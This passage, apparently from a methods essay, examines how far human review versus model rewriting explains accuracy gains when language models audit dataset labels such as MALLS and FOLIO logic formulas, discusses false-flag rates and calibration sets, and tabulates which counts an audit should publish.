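The reviews can't account for most of that improvement, though. In MALLS, 58 of 100 formulas were already correct, and five reviews could fix at most five more. To reach 90, Gemma's replacements must have fixed a net 27 or more. In FOLIO, about 55 reviews could raise the number of correct formulas from 158 to at most 213. Reaching 90 percent accuracy requires 248, so the model must have made at least 35 of the repairs. The results are good evidence for letting a strong model rewrite formulas and having people check the doubtful ones, but they don't show that a person could find most of the errors by reading a twentieth of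 a dataset.

The number of reviews saved also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini and the prompts that gave it the best overall results, reaching 90 percent required reviewing about 46 percent of FOLIO and 37 percent of MALLS. A real reviewer would sometimes accept a plausible but wrong replacement, which the simulation rules out.

The method assumes that models rarely flag correct formulas. Gemma flagged only about 3 percent of those in FOLIO, or about five formulas. But in a dataset of 10,000 labels with 100 errors, flagging 3 percent of the 9,900 correct labels would produce 297 false flags. Even if the model caught every error, about three-quarters of its flags would be false, and each could replace a good label with a bad one. When the team ran the method on 213 student answers that instructors had already verified, accuracy fell by up to 5 percent. In a dataset with a 1 percent error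 rate, a drop that large would outweigh the gain from correcting every error.

The calibration set the paper recommends for testing this assumption shouldn't be too small. If a model flags 3 of 100 correct labels, the 95 percent interval for its false flag rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

### What an audit should publish

Other people can calculate bounds on e or redo the analysis under a different definition of an error only if the audit reports enough counts.

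| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of labels, the number flagged and the score threshold | Calculate the flag rate f and a minimum for e |
| The rule for selecting labels to review, with each label's chance of selection | Weight the rulings, or see which labels they don't represent |
| The number of rulings in each category, separately for flagged and unflagged labels | Recalculate the confirmation rate c under a narrower or broader definition |
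| What reviewers saw before they ruled | Judge how far the critic's verdict or the original label could have swayed them |
| The size and results of a random sample of unflagged labels, even if it contained no errors | Put an upper limit on u |
| The results on planted errors and refuted claims | Set ranges for the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity |

Ye and colleagues ranked the medical scores by the disagreement between the original and recomputed labels, counting any "not computable" answer as the largest possible disagreement, and sampled 50 items from the ranked list. They report what the physicians could see while scoring.

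A file with one row per reviewed label would be even more useful than summary counts. Each row should give the critic's score, the probability of selection, the reviewers' separate votes before any discussion, and the final ruling. The file should also mark planted items so that nobody counts them as natural errors.
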